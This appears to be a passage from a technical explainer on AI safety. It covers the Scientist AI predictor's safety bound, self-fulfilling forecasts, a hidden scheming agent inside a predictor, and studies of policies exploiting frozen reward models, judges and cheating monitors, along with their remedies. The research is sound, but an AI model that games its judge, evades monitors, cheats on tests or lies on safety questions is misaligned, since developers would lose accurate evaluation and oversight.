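K measures how well the features visible to training pick out dangerous predictors, and K_μ measures how far the random starting point favours them. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. Predictors in the band can differ in d ways, and Ψ sets how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows. Suppose the first three terms add up to 200 and d is one million. If Ψ is 0.001, the exponent is −800 and the share is negligible, but if Ψ is 0.0001, the exponent is +100 and the bound places no limit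 on the share. Bengio and colleagues warn that Ψ can fall sharply if a network can make the harmful errors with little effect on its loss.

Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where training is supposed to end. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by searching a band and finding many, but they couldn't prove it by finding none.

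A simpler argument applies at the end of training. As Q approaches Pₙ, its guarded deployment becomes as safe as Pₙ's. This argument doesn't require C_bad, but it does require Q to become accurate and Pₙ to be safe.

The theorem measures harm by Pₙ rather than by actual outcomes. If the dataset contains nothing about a new toxin, Pₙ may give a very low probability that its recipe will hurt anyone, and a predictor that gives a similarly low probability will count as safe. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

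### What exists so far

LawZero appears not to have published results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. The one experiment on its *Research* page tested whether existing language models, rather than Scientist AI, could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity. They could, often with perfect accuracy. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio were still writing about Scientist AI's "design requirements".

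Bengio described the plan on 16 April 2026 in an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. LawZero would start with a rough version that probably wouldn't meet the conditions of the theorem. It also intends to train small models from scratch and to fine-tune existing ones. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but the guarantees require training from scratch. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July. Its immediate aim was a guardrail for other companies' models, and it hadn't decided on its eventual product.

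### A forecast that makes itself true

In the earlier example of a bank whose depositors react to a published forecast, only one forecast was accurate. Suppose instead that a forecast below 50 percent reassures depositors and leaves the chance of failure at 5 percent, while a forecast above 50 percent starts a run and raises the chance to 90 percent. Forecasts of 5 and 90 percent are then both accurate, so accuracy alone isn't enough to decide which one to publish.

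A forecaster trained on the accuracy of its published forecasts would choose the more predictable future. The average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for a forecast of 5 percent and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for one of 90 percent, so the forecaster would publish 5 percent and the bank would probably survive. But if a run made failure 99 percent likely, a forecast of 99 percent would have an error of 0.0099, and the forecaster would learn to start the run. The stop-gradient method that Treutlein and Hudson analyse removes this incentive. A forecaster trained with it would settle on 5 or 90 percent, depending on whether it started below or above 50 percent.

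In Scientist AI, the scaffold makes the choice. It asks Q how likely the bank would be to fail if the scaffold published a given forecast q. A forecast is consistent if

q = Q(the bank fails | do(publish q)).

The do() notation marks publication as an action from outside, so publishing a forecast can affect what depositors do next but not the probabilities Q assigns to past events. Without the notation, a published forecast of 90 percent might raise the probability Q assigns to the bank's accounts having already been bad.

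Q gives only one answer for each value of q, so the scaffold chooses among the consistent forecasts by a written rule. If the rule is to prefer the lower chance of harm, the scaffold publishes 5 percent. The guardrail leads to the same choice. If the bank's chance of failure would also be 5 percent with no forecast, publishing 90 percent adds 5.1 to the log-odds of failure, while publishing 5 percent adds nothing.

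Sometimes no forecast is consistent with the outcome it leads to. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose forecast chance of failure is above 50 percent, which cuts its actual chance to 5 percent. The regulator ignores the other banks, and each then has a 90 percent chance of failing. The scaffold's most accurate forecast is 50 percent, which is 40 points too low. It can publish that forecast or withhold it.

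A rule about harm won't always settle which forecast to give. Bengio gives the example of an election in which voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win, so choosing the less harmful forecast means choosing the better candidate. The check also covers only one answer at a time and holds the rules for the others fixed, so it could miss a run that thousands of separate forecasts cause together.

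Demski expects a predictor that ignores its own influence to be relatively safe, but he doesn't endorse the design. He thinks it could accidentally produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies if people came to trust it widely. He would prefer that such systems tell users when each of several forecasts would come true if made, and leave the important choices to people. A written rule in the scaffold makes the choice between forecasts visible, but users can influence that choice only if the rule lets them.

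### Could a predictor contain an agent?

Demski's more basic objection is that training a predictor only on whether statements are true or false can't rule out hypotheses that use predictions as actions. Two predictors could give identical answers about every past record, with one always reporting its best estimate and the other doing so only until a false answer would serve some goal it has. Both would fit the training data equally well, and later data might not distinguish them either. If the second predictor's goal were for the bank to fail and it published a 90 percent chance of failure, the bank would fail about as often as predicted.

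Byrnes responds to Demski by proposing to choose the predictor from a limited class of models, such as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. He thinks that advanced AI doesn't need a predictor that can run arbitrary computations, and that the rest of the system can provide the agency. His proposal can't be applied to Scientist AI without changes, because Scientist AI's predictor is a large neural network and its hypotheses about the world include computer programs of any length.

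Bengio and colleagues discuss the general worry that a hidden goal-seeker could emerge inside the network, though they don't reply to Demski by name. They point out that Pₙ can contain models of scheming agents without being a scheming agent itself. If the evidence suggested that there was a hidden scheming agent, Pₙ would assign a high probability to the harm that agent might do, and the guardrail would become more cautious.

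They reply that, in an imperfect predictor, a hidden agent would have to give wrong answers to questions about harm, which the objective penalises. The Explainer makes lying even harder, because a false conclusion has to fit the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. They concede that the network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words, and that the check could miss them.

The penalty for lying could be very small, though, because J averages over a vast number of questions. Suppose 1 percent of the training questions concern safety, and a hidden agent lies on one in a thousand of those by answering 0 when the right answer is 0.5. Under squared error, these lies add 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000025 to the loss. Training could easily fail to remove such a small error.

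The reply therefore depends mostly on dangerous predictors being rare, which is hardest to establish for predictors that contain a hidden agent. A single planning mechanism could produce 10,000 coordinated errors, which would be very unlikely to arise from separate accidents. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour well needs some way to represent planning, so training might build much of that mechanism anyway. Under the theorem, Demski's objection becomes a question about the sizes of R_shell and C_bad, neither of which has yet been measured. Demski thinks that excluding such agents would require at least a richer training signal, which he calls complete feedback, and that even this wouldn't be enough.

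### Using the predictor to train a policy

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant with a finished Scientist AI predictor, Q. For each action the assistant proposes, the scaffold uses Q to estimate the probability that the action will achieve the user's goal without causing harm. This probability is the assistant's reward.

Consequence-invariance would hold if the company froze Q first, because Q's training would end before the assistant's began. It would fail if the company chose Q because it produced a good assistant, or kept updating Q based on how well the assistant did under Q's scores.

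Claims would also stay separate from facts, which would be useful here. If the assistant wrote that all its tests had passed, Q would receive this as something the assistant had written and could treat it like the manufacturer's advertisement. An ordinary reward model doesn't have this distinction built in.

The accuracy guarantee would no longer hold, because it allows errors on rare questions, and training a policy can make those questions common. Suppose Q is badly wrong about one action in 10,000. An assistant that tried 1.6 million actions during training would encounter about 160 of these errors by chance. Q could be designed to give no score when its confidence is low, but this wouldn't catch the errors it makes with high confidence.

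The safety bound would also be much weaker, for a related reason. Dangerous predictors are supposed to be rare because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Errors scattered at random through Q might never cause serious harm in ordinary use, but a policy in training could learn where they are and combine them into a strategy, so many more predictors would be dangerous in this role.

Bengio acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that a separately trained policy could find mistakes in the guardrail, and he called the fully adversarial case "hopeless". He proposes to train the policy and the guardrail together, as one network that answers different questions, and to stop the policy from optimising where the guardrail is uncertain. He says that similar mathematics would cover such an agent, but the 2026 paper proves its bound only for the predictor.

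## How a policy exploits a judge it cannot change

A frozen, sealed judge can still overrate some outputs, as it did the molasses loaf. Judge exploitation means finding such outputs to get a higher score from an intact judge or critic. The policy can do this without knowing anything about the judge, because training favours outputs that score highly.

### Picking the top of many noisy scores

Suppose a baker makes ten equally good loaves and a judge scores each one. The judge's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, so the judge favours no loaf in advance. But on average, the judge overrates the top-scoring loaf by about 1.5 points. With 100 loaves, the judge overrates it by about 2.5 points, and with 1,000, by about 3.2.

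These figures come from an exact formula that Cook (2022) gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. For the largest of n draws it reduces to

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one draw lands there and the other n − 1 all fall below it.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In its example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth zero, but the one that looks best appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

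Real options differ in quality, so part of a high score is usually deserved. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the undeserved part when a system tests K candidate changes on fresh data and picks the best scorer:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Suppose 100 loaves vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors have the same standard deviation. Then σ is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. The baker still gains by choosing the loaf with the highest score, but that loaf is only about 1.8 points better than average, while its score is about 3.5 points above average.

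The result is worse when most candidates are harmful. If a new recipe makes the bread one point worse and the test has a standard error of one point, the recipe passes about 16 percent of the time. When it passes, it looks half a point better on average, which is an overestimate of 1.5 points.

### Critics that overestimate

The same selection effect can occur inside a learner. Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) of an action's value towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The maximum picks the next action with the highest estimate, which favours overrated actions, and the error passes back to earlier states. Suppose every state in a long task offers ten equally good actions, each rated with a fresh standard normal error. Taking the maximum then adds about 1.54 to the estimate at each step. With γ = 0.9, the total overestimate settles at 0.9 × 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or about 14 points.

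An actor-critic learner doesn't compute this maximum, but its policy shifts towards actions the critic rates highly. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that this also produces overestimates under fairly mild conditions, and measured clear overestimation on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping. They warned of a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the policy takes it more often, and the error grows over many updates.

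As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates as the target. The lower of two independent standard normal errors averages −0.56, so the estimates may be too low. The researchers prefer this to overestimation because the policy avoids underrated actions, which keeps the low estimates from spreading. Taking the minimum also favours actions whose values the critics estimate precisely. If an action's errors are ten times smaller, its value is underestimated by only about 0.06 on average.

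If an ordinary critic overrates an action, the real rewards it receives after the policy tries that action can correct its estimate. A frozen reward model never gets this correction.

### When more training makes the output worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against a frozen reward model for a long time. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

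They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed one of two curves:

- d(α − βd), when the model wrote n responses and the proxy picked the best;
- d(α − β log d), when reinforcement learning changed the policy itself.

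The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, picking the response the reward model scores highest raises the gold score until d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. The gold score then falls, and at d = 4 the chosen responses are no better than the model's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

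Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters began to fall at almost the same distance from its starting point as that of a policy with 1.2 billion, although Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected gold score is

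average gold score + h² × (proxy score − average proxy score),

with h² as before, provided that the gold scores are also normally distributed. The gold score then lags behind the proxy, but it always rises along with it. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy changes.

Suppose a judge learned from loaves with up to 40 grams of honey, and in those loaves every 10 grams added half a mark. A straight line fits this data well. It also predicts that 200 grams will add ten marks, although the data included no loaves with that much honey. A policy that follows the line will end up making an inedible loaf.

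*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that common safeguards don't prevent such errors. In its example, the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from a randomised experiment, and the analysts evaluate their choice on data they didn't use to make it. The model can still predict a large benefit from a choice that delivers none, because the optimiser picks a point where data are scarce.

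Direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. The policy still learns from a limited set of comparisons, and it can come to produce outputs they don't cover.

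### Small policies against frozen judges

An October 2026 experiment shows the same weakness in judges that are ordinary language models. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Wang first trained both on 2,000 worked solutions, after which the smaller model correctly answered 33 percent of 200 held-out problems and the larger answered 61 percent.

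During reinforcement learning, a frozen judge read each problem and proposed solution, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the final answer was correct. It didn't see the correct answer. The reward was the judge's probability of "yes", rescaled to match how often solutions with that probability had been correct before training. The policy wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems per step, and GRPO compared the solutions within each group. Training lasted 150 to 250 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

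Wang paired the two policies with eight judges from three model families, in 12 combinations. He measured each judge's initial quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. For each pairing, he set an acceptance threshold at the score that let through 80 percent of the policy's right answers before training.

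The last column of the table gives the fooled fraction, which measures how much the policy learned to fool its judge. If the judge accepts a share F₀ of wrong answers before training and a share F later, the fooled fraction is (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀). In the first row, the share rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so the fooled fraction is 0.31/0.84, or 0.37. Wang averaged this fraction over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC at start | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Fooled fraction |
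|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 |
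| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 61% → 47% | Not recorded | 0.98 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, and no pairing's average gain reached 4 percentage points at any time in training. The policies fooled better judges less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the fooled fraction, though the 95 percent interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14).

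In a control experiment, Wang kept the training recipe but rewarded answers for being correct. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve in the earlier runs was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the recipe may have been too short or too weak to teach it much. But the recipe doesn't explain why the smaller policy's accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges, because its accuracy stayed at about its original level in the control runs.

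One accepted answer came from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy under the strongest judge. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, when the sum is 41. The judge scored this answer 0.82 out of 1.

Of 220 wrong answers that the judges accepted and Wang examined, 127 first went wrong in the choice of method, 54 in the arithmetic and 28 in copying a fact from the problem. The answers were fluent and confident, and the policies had written answers of this kind before reinforcement learning began. The judges accepted between 16 and 56 percent of wrong answers at the start, so training only had to make the kinds of mistakes they accepted more common.

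The training logs could have misled a developer, because the accuracy of the sampled training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, by as much as 24 points. In the four cases that Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because the policy had become less random. Its samples increasingly matched the answer that was already most likely, and that answer was right about as often as before.

Wang designed the study to find out whether the pace of exploitation depends on the judge's own quality or on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. In one planned comparison, the pairing with the larger gap in ability reached a fooled fraction of one half 3.5 times sooner, which is evidence against the gap explanation. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Model family also matters. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fairly similar AUCs against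 the smaller policy, but their fooled fractions ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

These are tiny models by 2026 standards. Each pairing had two to four runs on a single kind of problem, and the judges replied without first solving the problem themselves. The only judge smaller than its policy was about as good at the mathematics, so the study provides little evidence about the case that worries safety researchers most, in which a policy is much more capable than its judge.

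### Keeping the policy close to where it started

The most common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from its starting point. The adjusted reward for an output y is

R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the average of this quantity gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

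Suppose 1 percent of a policy's answers contain a flaw that the judge wrongly rewards with an extra point. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of such answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and produces them more than 99 percent of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of e², and the share reaches only about 7 percent. The penalty equally limits a real improvement that starts at 1 percent and earns an extra point, because it restricts how far the policy moves whether the change is good or bad.

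In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty. They therefore likened the penalty's effect to that of stopping training early, but cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Recent experiments also suggest that the penalty isn't enough at the strengths people use. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a policy with 1.1 billion parameters against a single reward model, with β set to 0.01. The gold score rose early and then collapsed. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a drift penalty throughout. On their hardest set of coding problems, the policy still learned to cheat in every run that had no other defence.

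### Penalising uncertainty

Another remedy lowers an output's score when the judge's estimate is uncertain. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies the simplest case, a choice among boxes with hidden rewards. The chooser sees an unbiased estimate y of each reward and knows its standard error σ. Picking the box with the largest estimate isn't the best rule. An alternative from earlier work picks the box with the largest y − cσ, where c is positive. With c = 0.5, an estimate of 7.5 with an error of 0.5 beats an estimate of 8 with an error of 2, because the adjusted values are 7.25 and 7.

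A reward model's score comes without a standard error, so developers often train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose four models score a suspicious answer 10, 5, 5 and 4, and an ordinary answer 5, 5, 6 and 6. The suspicious answer has the higher average, 6 to 5.5, but the ordinary answer ranks higher if developers use the lowest score (5 to 4) or subtract half the variance from the average (about 5.4 to 3.3).

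Disagreement between models reveals an error only if they don't all share it. If all four learned from loaves with dark crusts, all four may give the molasses loaf a 9. Wang found that judges share some errors. A Llama judge rejected most of the wrong answers that the weakest Qwen judge had accepted, but it made some of the same mistakes as the stronger Qwen judges. Wong and colleagues found more overlap. After a policy trained against one judge, three other judges were also much less accurate on its outputs. A panel of judges may therefore offer less protection than its size suggests.

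In October 2026, Fu and Xue compared their own method of combining reward models with four others. Three of these combined the scores of four models by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average with a variance penalty. The fourth averaged the weights of three models to make one. Fu and Xue's method copies parts of one network several times, trains the copies as specialists alongside a shared general part, and then merges everything into a single model. It generally achieved higher gold scores than the other methods, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one ordinary reward model.

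The gold score under the merged model still fell after its peak. All the proxies in this comparison were weak. The best merged model predicted people's preferences correctly only 58 to 61 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so it may have missed errors they all shared.

### Dropping rubric items at random

Rubrics give a policy fixed targets. If every rubric includes a criterion such as "well organised", a policy can satisfy it by opening every answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured how much this matters by grading answers with two judges. The cheaper judge supplied the reward, and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, checked the policy every 20 steps on prompts it had not trained on.

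For a policy with 8 billion parameters trained on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If one judge were merely too generous by a constant amount, the two curves would have the same shape. The pattern could arise if the stronger judge's errors changed along with the policy, but late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that their quality did fall.

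The remedy removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is removed.

If each criterion drops out with probability f, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by a factor of 1 − f. The variance of the lead is

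f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²,

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is the answer's lead on that criterion. Suppose one answer leads by satisfying a single criterion worth 4 points, and another by satisfying four criteria worth 1 point each. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 for the narrow lead and 1 for the broad one, so the policy gets a noisier signal from the trick than from the all-round improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as an established explanation.

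The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, by which time the decline had set in.

| Policy size | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
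| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so if only some of the copies are dropped, the rest still reward the same trick. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a block, which raises that chance to 50 percent. Grouping added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score.

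The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table, because nearly every figure comes from one training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2, but the other scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The gain from dropping blocks is also uncertain in this case, since it appears in the later pair of runs but reverses in the earlier pair. The science gains are larger and more consistent.

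Dropout mainly slows the decline. Peak scores were similar with and without it, and on science questions the 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer able to check the policy against a stronger judge could get much of the same benefit by stopping training at the peak.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A frozen judge makes the same mistake every time it sees the same output, so a policy that finds an overrated answer can keep producing it. Errors that varied independently each time the judge scored an answer would do much less harm. They would cancel out over many training steps, as the unavoidable fine did for REINFORCE, because they would not favor one kind of answer over another.

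Wong and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with monitors, additional evaluators that look for cheating and subtract a penalty from the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on coding problems and compared real monitors with artificial ones, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. With the 90 percent artificial monitor, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, against about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The policy couldn't raise the reward for cheating, because nothing it did affected when the monitor would fail. Against real monitors, it learned to cheat in ways they missed.

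A judge's accuracy on a fixed test therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a training signal. Wong and colleagues tried four language models as monitors, all with similar accuracy before training. During training, the more capable models generally lost less accuracy and prevented more cheating. This is consistent with Wang's correlation, because his judges differed widely in quality from the start. Wong's result may help explain Plesner and colleagues' finding that judges with higher agreement didn't reliably train better policies.

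Accurate labels don't guarantee a robust evaluator either. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to score the steps of mathematical solutions from correct labels, and another using only a language model's own estimates of which steps were right. Policies quickly learned to exploit the model trained on labels. They exploited the other model less often and less severely.

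Wong and colleagues found that weak or rare penalties from a monitor left cheating worthwhile, while strong ones suppressed it but increased the incentive for the policy to learn to evade the monitor. Easier training problems reduced cheating because honest attempts succeeded more often and so earned more reward. On the easiest set, 60 percent of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the hardest. Developers can also retrain a judge on the outputs that fooled it, but this requires new labels and means the judge is no longer fixed.

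Wong and colleagues combined a more sensitive threshold, easier problems and a more capable judge in two other tasks, one on medical advice and one on short biographies. These changes cut bad behaviour on the medical task to about the level seen in training without the loophole, and fully stopped the policy from inventing facts in the biographies. But across all their experiments, no method completely prevented cheating without some loss of performance.

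## What it costs to keep the two parts separate

Freezing the judge prevents the policy from changing it, but also prevents the judge from learning about anything the policy starts doing later. Retraining keeps the judge up to date, but lets the policy influence what the judge learns. Separation also takes memory and computing time, and can make both networks learn the same things. A sealed predictor gets no information about which predictions the policy needs.

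### Keeping the judge up to date

In one of the first large experiments with learned rewards, Christiano, Leike and colleagues encountered the problem of a reward predictor becoming outdated. Their 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describes training policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward predictor learned from these choices while the policy learned from the predictor, and people kept rating the policy's newest clips.

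For comparison, the researchers trained predictors using only labels collected at the start. In these tests, a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels instead of human raters. On the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations that the early clips didn't cover.

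Continuous feedback also has a weakness, because the policy determines which clips the raters can see. Christiano and colleagues suspected that when contractors worked at an uneven pace, their labels were concentrated in narrow parts of a game. For the Atari games, they trained the predictor on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence. But a predictor retrained this way can become less accurate on earlier clips.

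People are also too slow to label everything a language model writes. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, use an answer checker to supply the new labels for mathematics problems. The checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects right answers written in an unexpected format. In one test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right, or 96 percent, but it accepted only 63 percent of all the right answers. Cooper uses the checker's acceptances to retrain a reward model that copes better with unusual formats:

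1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. The reward model reads the problem, the known correct answer and each solution, and gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. GRPO updates the policy from these scores.
3. The system randomly picks one of the solutions that the checker accepts, as a good example.
4. A second language model rewrites this solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer is wrong.
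5. The reward model trains on the pair, using the same loss as for human comparisons.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B policy | Llama 3.2 1B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Answer checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Reward model retrained by Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

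With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120, while its reward rose to nearly 1. The policy exploited the reward model even though that model, unlike Wang's judges, was given the correct answer. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7 percent throughout retraining. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that such a test poorly predicts how well a judge will work in training. But Cooper beat the answer checker alone by only about half a point, so it added little where a good checker already existed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that Cooper depends on having such a checker.

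Cooper keeps the reward model's separate objective and write protection but not its input protection, because the good examples come from the policy. If the policy finds wrong answers that the checker accepts, the reward model will learn to score them highly. The bad examples are rewritten solutions, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own wrong answers as bad examples, including those it wrongly scored highly. If the checker accepts none of the solutions to a problem, Cooper skips the reward model's update, so a policy that stopped solving problems would also stop the reward model from learning.

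*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. R2M needs no new labels. The researchers had found that in the policy's deeper layers, two responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels.

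A small added module extracts a summary, H_policy, from these states. R2M combines it with the reward model's own summary of the text, H_text:

H = (1 − ω)H_policy + ωH_text

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training, so the reward model relies more and more on the policy's states. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the preferred and rejected ones. It trains only the added module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole reward model. A second term in the loss pushes the scores further apart.

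Huang and colleagues tested R2M on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's responses with those of a reference model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won 30.2 percent of comparisons after training with an ordinary frozen reward model and 38.2 percent after training with R2M. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. Most of the improvement in win rate came from the hidden states, since retraining the scoring layer without them gave a win rate of only 31.8 percent. Replacing them with random noise gave 26.4 percent.

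R2M gives up more protection than Cooper does. The reward model's new labels come from its own scores, so if the molasses loaf scores highest in its group, training will raise its score further. Huang and colleagues argue that random scoring errors average out, but a consistent preference for dark crusts would not average out. The reward model's objective stays only partly separate. Training still doesn't reward the model for helping the policy, but it no longer checks the model's judgments against outside evidence.

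Input protection is also weaker, because every policy update changes the hidden states that the reward model takes as input, so the same response can receive a different score after an update. R2M keeps write protection, since the policy's updates don't change the reward model's parameters. The gain in held-out accuracy suggests that the self-made labels did no overall harm in these runs, but the dialogue runs used only about 51,000 responses.

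### Four models in memory

A standard PPO run for a language model uses four models:

- the policy
- the critic, which predicts the final score from an unfinished response
- the reward model, which supplies that score
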